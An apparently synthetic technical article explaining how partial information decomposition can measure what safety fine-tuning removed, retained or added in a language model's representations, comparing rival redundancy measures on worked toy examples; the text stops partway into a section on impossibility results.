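# Measuring what fine-tuning changed by decomposing the information two checkpoints share

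## The question and the four kinds of information

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method in information theory for dividing up the information that several source variables provide about a target variable. Williams and Beer introduced it in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) because the classical theory can measure how much information two sources provide together but cannot separate the information both provide from the information they provide only in combination. Neuroscientists became its main early users.

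The same arithmetic applies to two versions of a neural network. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to change how a language model handles harmful requests or other unwanted behaviour, and developers can compare the model before and after it. PID might show which information in the model's internal states the training removed, added or left unchanged, and perhaps in which layers. No published study appears to have done this for safety training. The closest is *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026), which studies models trained to forget part of their training data. The rest of the evidence comes from related problems, some more similar to this one than others.

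### The same prompts in two versions of a model

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. B is the checkpoint before a round of training, and A is the one after it. Given a prompt, each checkpoint computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. The activations at one chosen layer are that checkpoint's representation of the prompt. The question is what information B's and A's representations each contain about the target, Y, which is some property of the prompt, such as whether it asks for something harmful.

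Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected data of this kind from Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model made by Meta. They fine-tuned one version to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and another to explain what is wrong with the particular request. They gave the original and both fine-tuned versions 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and recorded the activations at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. On these activations they trained probes, small classifiers that predict the target from a representation. The probes were right on about 99.7% of prompts kept out of their training, at an early, a middle and the final layer of all three versions.

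The versions nonetheless refused at different rates. On 520 AdvBench prompts, the two trained versions refused 315 and 352 times, and an uncensored baseline refused 224 times. So training changed the model's answers, but probes could still tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly. It is less clear what the probes detected, because every harmful prompt came from AdvBench and every harmless one from Alpaca. Zhang and colleagues warn that a probe could reach the same score by using differences in source, topic or phrasing.

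Refusal rates alone could not have shown any of this. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. The model's internal states may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may separate them as before while the model refuses less. The refusal rate can be the same in both cases. The team trained probes on eight chat models and applied the frozen probes to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two classes in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Cao and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows what a model's states carry, which may differ from what the model uses. This caution applies equally to PID.

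### From accuracy to bits

PID works with amounts of information, so the first step is to replace accuracy by bits. The entropy of the target, H(Y), measures how uncertain an observer is about Y before seeing anything else. For a target with two equally common values, like harmful and harmless in the 600 prompts above, it is exactly one bit. Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty from knowing another variable:

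I(Y; B) = H(Y) − H(Y | B)

Here H(Y | B) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after observing B's representation. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that mutual information is zero only when the two variables are independent and that, unlike correlation, it captures every form of dependence.

In the Llama experiment, a two-way classifier with an error rate of 0.3% leaves at most about 0.03 bits of uncertainty, by a standard bound called Fano's inequality. If the reported accuracy is right, each of the three representations carried at least 0.97 of the one available bit.

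The averages are taken over prompts. A checkpoint's representation is a fixed function of its input, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompts, and a different set of prompts can give different amounts of information for the same two models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used a set in which alarming words also occur in harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Probes on four base models, which had not been through chat training, scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on this set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Those probes extracted well under the full bit, which leaves room for two checkpoints to differ.

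### Why two totals are not enough

Comparing I(Y; B) with I(Y; A) shows whether the amount of information about the target went up or down, but it can miss a change in what that information is. Suppose that half of all prompts are harmless, a quarter ask for help with violence and a quarter ask for help with fraud. The target is still whether the prompt is harmful. Before training, the model's representation registers only requests about violence. After training, it registers only requests about fraud.

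Each representation gives certainty about a quarter of the prompts and a modest hint about the rest, for a total of 0.31 bits in both B and A. If the training had instead done nothing, so that A registered violence exactly as B does, both totals would still be 0.31 bits. The totals therefore can't distinguish a complete replacement of one signal by another from no change at all.

The two cases differ in a third quantity, the information that both representations give together, I(Y; B, A). If the signal was replaced, an observer with both checkpoints can identify every harmful prompt, so the joint information is the full bit. If nothing changed, the second checkpoint adds nothing to the first, and the joint information stays at 0.31 bits. Any comparison of checkpoints therefore needs both representations of the same prompts, not just two probe scores from separate evaluations.

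### Three equations, four unknowns

PID treats the two representations as sources and divides their joint information into four parts. Redundant information (Red) is what each source carries on its own. Unique information is what one source carries and the other does not, so there are two such parts, Uni_B and Uni_A. Synergistic information (Syn) appears only when an observer reads the sources together. The parts relate to the measurable totals as follows:

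I(Y; B) = Red + Uni_B

I(Y; A) = Red + Uni_A

I(Y; B, A) = Red + Uni_B + Uni_A + Syn

Subtracting the first line from the second gives I(Y; A) − I(Y; B) = Uni_A − Uni_B. The change in the total is what the training added minus what it removed. In the violence-and-fraud case, these two terms are equal, so the change is zero however large they are.

Four small cases show each part by itself. Three come from Williams and Beer, and in each the target is one fair bit.

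| Case | I(Y; B) | I(Y; A) | I(Y; B, A) | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A are both copies of Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit redundant |
| B is a copy of Y, A is constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit unique to B |
| A is a copy of Y, B is constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit unique to A |
| Y is the exclusive-or of B and A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit synergistic |

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. If A and B are independent coin flips and Y is their exclusive-or, knowing only one of them leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, but knowing both determines Y. Liardi and colleagues compare synergy to an encrypted letter and a second letter containing the key, where neither letter alone gives the recipient any part of the message.

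All four rows follow from the equations alone, provided that no part can be negative. In most cases, the equations are not enough. Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that there are three equations and four unknowns, so one part must be defined separately. The other three then follow by subtraction. Redundancy is usually the part defined.

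In the violence-and-fraud case, the result depends heavily on that choice. If r is the redundant information, then B and A each have 0.31 − r bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.38 + r. With r = 0, the training removed 0.31 bits and added 0.31 others, which fits the example. With r = 0.31, it removed and added nothing, and the synergy rises to 0.69. The measured totals are consistent with any r from 0 to 0.31. One common rule sets redundancy to the smaller of the two mutual informations, which gives r = 0.31 and therefore no loss, even though the training discarded the whole original signal. *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions* (Lizier, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2018) recounts a similar criticism of Williams and Beer's own formula, that it did not distinguish sources with the same information from sources with the same amount of it.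 Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID, with no consensus on the best.

The totals do determine the difference between synergy and redundancy, which is 0.38 bits here for every value of r. Before 2010, researchers usually worked with this difference, called interaction information, and read a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. In PID, both can be present at once, so a positive value means only that there is more synergy than redundancy.

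The choice of formula matters much less when both checkpoints carry nearly all the information about the target. In the Llama experiment, each representation left at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about which set a prompt came from. Under any measure that keeps all parts non-negative, each unique part and the synergy can therefore be at most 0.03 bits, and redundancy must be at least 0.94 bits. For that target and those prompts, a full decomposition would add almost no information beyond the probe scores. PID is more useful for harder targets, where the checkpoints carry only part of the information.

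### What the parts mean for B and A

Three of the four parts are easy to interpret when comparing checkpoints. Information unique to B was present before training but not after, so it was lost. Information unique to A was gained in training, and redundant information, which is available from either checkpoint, was retained. Goel and colleagues interpret the parts the same way in their unlearning audit, where they count information unique to the old model as successfully forgotten and redundant information as left over.

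None of these is good or bad in itself, because a developer may want a large loss when making a model forget how to build a weapon, but retention or gain when training it to recognise dangerous requests. "Lost" means lost at the layer and token under study. Cao and colleagues read their fine-tuned models at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting that follows it, just before the answer. Among the models whose refusals had weakened, the frozen probe kept about all of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests at the first point and a median of 38% at the second. Separation is not the same as mutual information, but the choice of where to measure matters for both.

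Information can count as retained even when its representation has changed. Liardi and colleagues note that work on PID generally assumes that relabelling a variable reversibly changes none of the parts. If training merely rotated the representation, or scrambled it in some other reversible way, all of the information would count as retained, although a classifier built for B might fail completely on A. Tsatsos ran a stricter test by applying the base-model probes, unchanged, to chat models that the developers had trained from the same bases. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 34 degrees, yet the probes' scores changed only by between −0.006 and +0.027. This is evidence that a particular readout survived, whereas PID measures whether the information survived in any form.

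Synergy is harder to interpret, because no deployed system reads both checkpoints at once. Suppose that half of all prompts are questions and half are commands, regardless of whether they are harmful. A's representation records only whether the prompt is a question, and B's records only whether "harmful" and "question" are both true or both false of it. Neither representation alone reveals anything about harm, but an auditor with both could work out whether each prompt is harmful. By the equations, this is one bit of synergy. That bit never affects what users of either checkpoint see, because no computation that starts from only one of the representations can recover it.

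Dissanayake, Hamman and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty with knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate a large teacher. In *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition*, they wanted to measure how much the student could still learn from the teacher. One candidate was conditional mutual information, which measures what the teacher's representation adds about the target once the student's is known. If the target is the exclusive-or of the two representations, this is one bit, even though the teacher's representation alone cannot predict the target at all. They used the teacher's unique information instead, which is zero in that case.

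Measuring what training removed by what B adds to A has the same problem, because that quantity is the sum of B's unique information and the synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives a toy example. In the notation used here, the target consists of three independent bits. B holds the first bit, the second bit, and the exclusive-or of the third with a random bit. A holds the second bit and the random bit. The decomposition gives one bit unique to B, one redundant and one synergistic. B adds two bits to A, but training can have lost only one of them, because B alone does not reveal the target's third bit.

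Synergy between checkpoints is thus best left out when counting losses and gains, but it is useful for checking the estimate of what training retained. The totals fix the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a formula that overstates the redundancy, which is the retained information, overstates the synergy by the same amount. A large synergy is therefore a reason to check the formula before trusting its estimate of retention.

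### Across checkpoints and within them

Everything so far has used a cross-checkpoint decomposition, in which the two sources are A's and B's representations. PID can also be applied to a training run through a within-checkpoint decomposition, in which a researcher takes parts of a single checkpoint as the sources, decomposes the information among them, then does the same for the next checkpoint and compares the results. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* points out that the interpretation of such an analysis generally depends on which variables fill which roles, and the two decompositions assign those roles differently.

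Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, followed the within-checkpoint design. Their sources were pairs of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between token positions. They recorded how strongly each head responded while the model generated 100 tokens, and measured the redundancy and synergy of each pair over time. They repeated this at successive stages of training for Pythia-1B, a small model whose developers released many intermediate checkpoints, and saw a pattern of synergy emerge in the middle layers. They analysed how the heads' activity carries forward in time, without pairing one checkpoint's activations with another's or using an outside label such as harmfulness.

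The two designs can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose two heads in checkpoint B both encode whether a prompt is harmful, and only one of them still does in checkpoint A. The information is redundant within B and unique to one head within A, so the within-checkpoint comparison shows a clear change. The cross-checkpoint decomposition of the whole layer shows full retention, because the layer still reveals whether the prompt is harmful in either checkpoint. Now suppose instead that one head encodes violence in B and fraud in A, in the proportions used earlier, while the other head does nothing. The first head has 0.31 bits of unique information within each checkpoint, so the two profiles match exactly, even though the model now responds to a different set of prompts.

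## How rival measures divide the same information

Once a researcher has the three totals for two checkpoints, the choice of redundancy measure determines the rest of the decomposition. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same round of training. A toy case small enough to work out by hand shows how much their results can differ.

### Two imperfect flags

Half of all prompts are harmful. Before training, the model's representation contains a single flag, which goes up for half of the harmful prompts and for none of the harmless ones. After training, the flag goes up for every harmful prompt and for half of the harmless ones. The training has exchanged misses for false alarms. There are four equally common kinds of prompt:

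| Share of prompts | Prompt | B's flag | A's flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | harmful | up | up |
| 1/4 | harmful | down | up |
| 1/4 | harmless | down | up |
| 1/4 | harmless | down | down |

When B's flag is up, the prompt is certainly harmful. The flag is down for three quarters of prompts, and a third of those are harmful, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so I(Y; B) = 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits. A has the reverse pattern, in which the prompt is certainly harmless when the flag is down, so I(Y; A) is also 0.311 bits. An observer who sees both flags is certain about the first and last rows and has even odds on the middle two, so I(Y; B, A) = 0.5 bits.

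### What no choice of measure can alter

The three equations of PID fix two differences between the parts, whichever measure supplies the redundancy. Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022), in *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions*, set out both identities before comparing five measures on neurons:

Uni_A − Uni_B = I(Y; A) − I(Y; B)

Syn − Red = I(Y; B, A) − I(Y; B) − I(Y; A)

For the two flags, the first difference is 0 and the second is 0.5 − 0.623 = −0.123. If r is the redundancy, each checkpoint has 0.311 − r bits of unique information and the synergy is r − 0.123.

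The net change, what training added minus what it removed, is the same under every measure. The turnover, what training added plus what it removed, falls by two bits for each bit the measure counts as redundant. Researchers can therefore find out whether the model carries more or less information about harm than before without using PID, but they have to choose a measure to find out how much of the old information survived.

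The totals do set limits if no part may be negative. Here r must then lie between 0.123 and 0.311, so training removed between 0 and 0.189 bits and added the same amount. More generally, when B carries more information than A, training must have removed at least the difference.

### Taking the smaller amount

Williams and Beer's original measure, I_min, starts from the information that a source gives about one particular value of the target:

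I(Y=y; B) = Σ_b p(b | y) log₂ [p(y | b) / p(y)]

For each value of Y, I_min takes the smaller of the amounts of information the two sources give about that value, then averages these minimums over all values. It uses the minimum because redundant information should be available from either source, whatever the target's value. In the example, B gives 0.208 bits about harmful prompts and 0.415 about harmless ones, while A gives 0.415 and 0.208. The smaller amount is 0.208 for both kinds of prompt, so the redundancy under I_min is 0.208 bits and each source's unique information is 0.104 bits.

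The minimum-mutual-information measure (MMI) takes the minimum only once, after averaging:

Red = min [I(Y; B), I(Y; A)]

Both totals are 0.311 bits, so the redundancy is also 0.311 bits. Neither checkpoint has any unique information, and the remaining 0.189 bits of the joint information are synergy. Under MMI, this training neither removed nor added information, although the flags disagree on half of all prompts and make opposite kinds of mistake. MMI gives zero unique information to both checkpoints whenever their totals are equal. When the totals differ, it counts all of the smaller one as redundant, so at least one of the unique parts is always zero. A checkpoint study that uses MMI can therefore find a loss or a gain, but never both.

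Even so, MMI is popular. It is simple to compute, and Barrett showed in 2015 that a broad class of redundancy measures reduces to it when two sources and a single-number target are jointly Gaussian. Kolchinsky (2026), in *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order*, points out that this does not extend to targets with several dimensions, because two sources can then carry information about different directions of the target. Barrett's result also doesn't cover a yes-or-no label such as harmfulness.

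MMI gives a useful upper bound on the redundancy from most other measures, including all those below with non-negative parts, because no source can share more information than it has. If training removed 0.2 bits according to MMI, it removed at least that much according to those measures.

### Keeping the pairs and varying the rest

BROJA takes its name from the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, who proposed it in 2014. Griffith and Koch arrived at an equivalent measure independently. BROJA defines unique information first and leaves redundancy to follow from it:

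Uni_B = min over Q of I_Q(Y; B | A)

Here I_Q(Y; B | A) is the information B adds about the target Y once A is known, computed under a distribution Q. The minimum is taken over every Q that keeps Y's real relationships with A and with B, but how often the two flags go up together can vary. If B adds something only because of how its flag coincides with A's, some Q will lack that contribution, so the minimum removes it.

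In the flagging example, A's flag is up for every harmful prompt and B's is down for every harmless one, so the two relationships determine all four rows of the table and leave nothing to vary. The minimum is therefore the actual value of I(Y; B | A), which is 0.5 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. A's unique information is also 0.189 bits, which leaves 0.123 bits of redundancy and no synergy. So there is no change under MMI, while under BROJA training removed 0.189 bits and added a different 0.189 bits.

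BROJA's defenders justify it by how useful information is for making decisions. Under this measure, B has unique information exactly when someone could make some decision about the target better with B than with A. Suppose a provider gains one point for suspending the sender of a harmful prompt and loses three for suspending anyone else. With B's flag, it can suspend the senders of a quarter of all prompts without a mistake, for an average gain of 0.25 points per prompt. With A's flag, a third of the suspensions would be wrong, so the provider would do better never to suspend anyone. A is better for deciding which prompts to let through without a check, if the scoring is similar, because only A's lack of a flag guarantees that a prompt is harmless. BROJA therefore gives each checkpoint a positive unique part.

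Dissanayake and colleagues gave the same reason for choosing BROJA to compare a teacher network with its student. They prove two properties that also apply to checkpoints. If the teacher's unique information is zero, the student has at least as much information about the task as the teacher. And replacing the teacher's representation with any function of it cannot raise the teacher's unique information. With B as the teacher, the second property means that a researcher who summarises B's activations before the analysis may underestimate the loss but cannot overestimate it, as long as A's activations stay the same.

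The main objection to BROJA, reported by Liardi and colleagues, is that its freedom to vary how the sources coincide can inflate the correlation between them and so overestimate redundancy. In the earlier violence-and-fraud case, B's flag went up only for requests about violence and A's only for requests about fraud, each a quarter of all prompts. Each flag is up for half of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, so both have the same relationship to the target "harmful or not". BROJA may therefore compare them under a distribution in which they always go up together. It gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and no loss, just as MMI does, although the model has stopped registering violence.

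A defender can reply that this answer is right, because either flag works equally well for any decision that depends only on whether a prompt is harmful. A developer who cares about the difference between violence and fraud should include it in the target. With a three-valued target (harmless, violence or fraud), each flag carries 0.811 bits and the two together carry all 1.5 bits. BROJA then gives 0.123 bits of redundancy and 0.689 bits unique to each checkpoint, which clearly shows the replacement. MMI still finds no loss, because the two flags carry equal amounts of information about the target.

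### Looking for a variable that both sources contain

A different approach is to look for the shared information itself. Griffith and colleagues proposed a measure that considers every variable Q that an observer could compute exactly from B alone and also exactly from A alone. The redundancy is the most that any such Q reveals about the target:

Red = max over Q of I(Q; Y), where Q is a function of B and also a function of A

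For the two flags, only a constant is a function of both A and B. A's flag is up in the first three rows of the table, so a function of A must have the same value in all three. B's flag is down in the last three rows, so if it is also a function of B, the fourth value must be the same too. The redundancy is therefore 0, and each checkpoint has 0.311 bits of unique information. Together these exceed the joint information of 0.5 bits, so the synergy is −0.123 bits.

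Griffith and Ho (2014), in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable*, defend this measure as a first step because any information it counts as redundant is indisputably so. Their own example shows that it can miss redundancy. Two sources agree in 999 of 1,000 cases, and the target is a copy of the first source. The second source carries 0.99 bits about the target, all of which the first also carries, but the measure gives zero redundancy because the sources differ in one case. Two checkpoints almost never agree on every prompt, so the measure would usually be zero for them too, which would imply that fine-tuning replaced everything.

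Griffith and Ho loosen the condition. Q need not be an exact function of either source, but it must add no information about the target once either source is known. This recovers the 0.99 bits in their example. For the two flags, it gives 0.082 bits of redundancy if Q can be any random variable, as Kolchinsky reads the definition, but the synergy is still slightly negative, at −0.041 bits. Dissanayake and colleagues proved that this redundancy never exceeds BROJA's. They used it in place of BROJA's when training a student model to acquire a teacher's knowledge, because it is easier to maximise. The same inequality makes it a conservative estimate of what a checkpoint retained, relative to BROJA.

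### Adding noise to either source

*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (Kolchinsky, 2022) further relaxes the idea of a common variable by using the Blackwell order, a ranking of information sources from decision theory. One source is below another in this order if someone could imitate it by adding random noise to the other. By Blackwell's theorem, this holds exactly when the lower source is never more useful than the higher one for any decision about the target Y. Blackwell redundancy is the most information about Y that any variable below both sources can carry.

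The best such variable in the flagging example is a third, noisier flag, which is up for two thirds of harmful prompts and one third of harmless ones. Anyone with B's flag can imitate it by raising the flag at random a third of the time when it is down, and anyone with A's flag can imitate it by lowering the flag at random a third of the time when it is up. The noisier flag carries 0.082 bits, which is the Blackwell redundancy. By this measure, each checkpoint has 0.230 bits of unique information.

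Those parts add up to 0.541 bits, more than the two checkpoints carry together. Kolchinsky accepts this. His framework defines synergy separately from redundancy, using the least informative variable that is above both sources. He calls the information in that variable the union information, and synergy is the joint information minus the union information. In the example, the union information is 0.5 bits and the synergy is zero. The first identity above still holds, but the second does not. Kolchinsky argues that the second is only an analogy with the sizes of overlapping sets, and notes that a similar rule fails for the dimensions of vector spaces.

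For checkpoints, this gives two measures of what training removed. One is B's unique information, 0.230 bits, which is everything in B beyond what both share. The other is what Kolchinsky calls excluded information, 0.189 bits, which is what the union has and A lacks. This second quantity equals BROJA's unique information for B. Kolchinsky's union information and synergy also match BROJA's in general. The two methods differ only in how they measure redundancy, because BROJA requires the parts to add up.

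Kolchinsky's 2026 paper argues for Blackwell redundancy mostly because of how it behaves with three or more sources, where BROJA's redundancy is undefined. He starts with two sources that are noisy readings of independent features of the target, so their redundancy should be zero. He then adds a third source that reads a mixture of the two features. The redundancy should still be zero, because adding a source should never increase the information that all of them share. Of the measures he compares, only Blackwell redundancy is zero in both cases. This advantage is small when comparing one model before and after training, but it would matter to a developer with checkpoints from several stages.

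Blackwell redundancy also has a drawback, because it can jump when the sources change only slightly. If the target is a copy of both sources and the sources are identical, all of the information is redundant. If they are nearly identical, the redundancy can fall to zero. Kolchinsky proves that no such jump can happen when the target has two values, so a harmful-or-harmless label avoids this problem, though a target with many categories may not.

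### One prompt at a time

The remaining measures work prompt by prompt. If a prompt is harmful and B's flag raises the probability of harm from 1/2 to 2/3, the flag gives log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits about that prompt. If the flag lowers the probability to 1/3, it gives −0.585 bits, which proponents of these measures call misinformation. Ordinary mutual information averages these terms and is never negative, but one of the parts it is divided into can be negative.

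Ince's common change in surprisal (2017) asks, for each prompt, whether both sources moved the observer in the same direction. Write i(y; b) for the information that B's flag gives about this prompt. The overlap between the two flags is

c = i(y; b) + i(y; a) − i(y; b, a)

The measure counts c only if all three terms on the right and c itself have the same sign, and otherwise counts zero. In the first row of the table, B's flag gives 1 bit, A's gives 0.415 and the two together give 1, so c is 0.415. In the middle rows, one flag points towards the truth and the other away from it, and the count is zero. The last row mirrors the first. The average is 0.208 bits. (Ince computes it under the most random distribution that has the right pairs of variables, but here there is only one.)

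The shared-exclusions measure of Makkeh and colleagues gets to the same number in a different way. It imagines an observer who learns only that at least one of the two readings is true, without being told which:

Red = average of log₂ [p(y | B=b or A=a) / p(y)]

For a prompt in the first row, the observer learns that B's flag is up or A's flag is up. That excludes only the fourth row, and two of the three remaining rows are harmful, so the gain is 0.415 bits. In the middle two rows, the statement is "B's flag is down or A's is up", which is true of every prompt, so the gain is zero. The fourth row again gives 0.415 bits, and the average over the four rows is 0.208 bits.

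Both measures happen to agree with I_min in this symmetrical example, but they differ from it in the violence-and-fraud case. I_min gives 0.311 bits of redundancy there, as do MMI and BROJA. Common change in surprisal gives zero, because on every harmful prompt one flag is up and the other is down, and on harmless prompts the signs don't match either. It therefore finds a loss of 0.311 bits and an equal gain, which is what happened. Shared exclusions gives −0.292 bits. On a request about violence, the observer learns that B's flag is up or A's is down, which rules out only the requests about fraud and so makes harm less likely.

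Both measures use the actual combinations of readings, so they can reflect that the flags went up for different prompts. However, they can also produce negative parts, and sometimes parts of surprising size. Kolchinsky tested common change in surprisal on a target that was a copy of the first of two correlated sources. The redundancy was usually larger than all the information the second source had about the target, so the second source's unique information was negative. The sign rule also makes the measure discontinuous, so a small change in the data can switch a contribution on or off. Shared exclusions has no such jumps. It is also differentiable, so researchers can train networks towards a chosen mix of redundant, unique and synergistic information, as Kay and colleagues note.

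Supporters of prompt-by-prompt measures don't regard negative parts as a defect, because a flag that is informative on average can still mislead on particular prompts, and these measures show which ones. They are therefore well suited to finding requests that a new checkpoint handles using worse evidence than the old one had. They are less suited to reporting what percentage of the information was lost.

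### When the two checkpoints read different bits

The best-known test case in this literature is the two-bit copy. The target consists of two independent fair bits, and each source contains a different one. For example, suppose half of all prompts are about weapons and, independently, half ask for step-by-step instructions. The target is both facts together. Checkpoint B registers only whether a prompt is about weapons, and checkpoint A registers only whether it asks for instructions. Each checkpoint carries one bit about the target and together they carry two, so any measure that satisfies the three equations must make the synergy equal to the redundancy.

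| Measure | Two flags: redundancy | Two flags: unique to each checkpoint | Two flags: synergy | Violence and fraud: redundancy | Two-bit copy: redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 1 |
| I_min | 0.208 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.311 | 1 |
| Common change in surprisal | 0.208 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.208 | 0.104 | 0.085 | −0.292 | 0.415 |
| BROJA | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |
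| Blackwell order | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0 (defined separately) | 0.311 | 0 |
| Common variable, relaxed | 0.082 | 0.230 | −0.041 | 0 | 0 |
| Common variable, exact | 0 | 0.311 | −0.123 | 0 | 0 |

(All amounts are in bits. The violence-and-fraud column uses the two-valued target.)

Under I_min and MMI, the two-bit copy has one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, so the model that forgot about weapons has lost nothing. Many researchers found this absurd, and Lizier and colleagues quote the objection that "the wires don't even touch". Griffith and Ho explain more exactly that if each source has one bit of its own about every value of the target, the smaller of the two amounts is always one bit, and I_min counts it as shared even though the sources share nothing. The example led Harder and colleagues to propose the identity property, which requires that when the target is a copy of both sources,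 the redundancy equals the mutual information between them, which is zero if they are independent.

The opposing argument, that A and B do share information, is stronger than it first looks. Suppose the four combinations of facts are numbered 1 to 4, ignoring the two separate questions they came from, and combination 1 is true. B's reading rules out 3 and 4, and A's rules out 2 and 4, so both rule out 4. Going from four possibilities to three is worth log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, which is exactly the redundancy that shared exclusions gives. Defenders of the measure say that because relabelling the target isn't supposed to change a PID, nobody can object that the target "really" consists of two separate bits. Finn and Lizier, whose pointwise measure treats informative and misleading contributions separately, accept a full bit of redundancy. In return, their measure lets a researcher decompose the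 target one piece at a time and get the same total in any order.

Chicharro draws the opposite conclusion from the same conflict and suggests dropping the requirement that relabelling leave the result unchanged, because the meaning of the target's components can matter. The dispute has lasted because some of these desirable properties are provably incompatible.

For safety training, the case for zero seems stronger. A developer who puts both facts in the target cares about each one separately, and would want to know that the new checkpoint no longer detects weapons. The 0.415 bits of shared exclusions are real, but they concern a combination that both checkpoints rule out, which is of little use for checking whether the model still detects a particular danger.

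### Choosing for a checkpoint study

Liardi and colleagues suggest that users choose a measure by asking what independent sources should share, whether negative parts would mean anything in their application, and how much noise their data contain. For noisy, high-dimensional data, they recommend measures that change smoothly with the underlying probabilities. BROJA and MMI meet this criterion, but common change in surprisal does not, and neither does Blackwell redundancy when the target has more than two values.

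MMI and BROJA set the lower and upper limits on the loss found by any measure that has no negative parts and whose unique information depends only on how each checkpoint separately relates to the target. For every distribution Q that BROJA considers, I_Q(Y; B | A) is the sum of B's unique information under such a measure and a synergy of zero or more. B's unique information therefore cannot exceed the minimum of I_Q(Y; B | A) over those distributions, which is BROJA's value. For the two flags, a careful report would give a net change of zero and a loss of between 0 and 0.189 bits, without settling which measure is right.

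A narrow range can still hide a change, though. In the violence-and-fraud case with the two-valued target, BROJA and MMI both give a loss of exactly zero, so neither detects the replacement. Only a finer target, or a measure that uses how the two checkpoints respond to the same prompts, can reveal it. The choice of target can therefore matter as much as the choice of measure, and a developer can usually say more about which distinctions between prompts matter than about which axioms redundancy should obey.

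## Proofs that the desired properties cannot all hold

Researchers have tried to settle which measure of redundancy is right by listing the properties it should have and looking for a formula that has them all. No such formula exists, because some of the properties contradict each other. With two checkpoints, a researcher who accepts the basic axioms has to give up only one of the main properties, the one that would let results for separate categories of harm add up to a result for all of them. The conflicts are more serious with three or more checkpoints.

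### Seven properties

Write Red(B, A; Y) for the redundancy of B and A about the target Y. Williams and Beer began with three axioms. Symmetry makes the order of the sources irrelevant:

Red(B, A; Y) = Red(A, B; Y)

Without it, the amount of information that training retained would depend on which checkpoint the researcher listed first. Self-redundancy sets the redundancy of a single source equal to its mutual information with the target:

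Red(B; Y) = I(Y; B)

Without it, what training removed and what it retained might not add up to what B contained.

The third axiom, monotonicity, is that adding a source never increases redundancy. If C is a checkpoint from a second round of training, then

Red(B, A, C; Y) ≤ Red(B, A; Y)

The axiom's inequality prevents a model from retaining more information through two rounds of training than through the first round alone. The axiom also requires the two sides to be equal when B or A is a function of C, which guarantees that two identical checkpoints share everything. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) gives a two-source formula that satisfies all the axioms it lists, but its list contains only the inequality. The formula replaces B with a copy that has the same relationship to the target but is otherwise independent of A, and counts whatever the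 copy adds to A as unique to B. Liardi and colleagues point out that this approach finds unique information even in identical sources. Suppose a flag goes up for half of harmful prompts and for no harmless ones, and training leaves it exactly as it was. The formula then gives a loss of 0.238 of the flag's 0.311 bits.

Non-negativity requires every part to be at least zero:

Red, Uni_B, Uni_A, Syn ≥ 0

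Without it, a study could find that training removed −0.1 bits, or that the model retained 120% of what B contained.

The identity property concerns a target that is a copy of both sources:

Red(B, A; (B, A)) = I(B; A)

A weaker version requires only that redundancy be zero when the two sources are independent. If a measure lacks even this property, a model that replaced one signal with an unrelated one can appear to have kept the first, as in the two-bit copy.

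The target chain rule applies when the target has two components, Y₁ and Y₂:

Red(B, A; (Y₁, Y₂)) = Red(B, A; Y₁) + Red(B, A; Y₂ | Y₁)

The last term is the redundancy about Y₂ among prompts with the same value of Y₁, averaged over those values. Ordinary mutual information satisfies a rule of the same form. A developer might measure how much a model retained about whether prompts are harmful, and then how much it retained about the kind of harm among the harmful ones. Without the chain rule, the two results need not add up to the amount the model retained about both.

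The last property is invariance under relabelling. For any reversible functions f, g and h,

Red(f(B), g(A); h(Y)) = Red(B, A; Y)

Without this property, rotating a layer's activations or listing the categories of harm in a different order could change the estimated loss. Tsatsos found that chat training does rotate the activations. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, consider this the least negotiable of the properties. They argue that information is a reduction in uncertainty, and that nobody's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

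### One target in two orders

In the same paper, Matthias and colleagues prove that non-negativity, the chain rule and relabelling invariance cannot all hold when there are two or more sources. This is the most important theorem for comparing two checkpoints.

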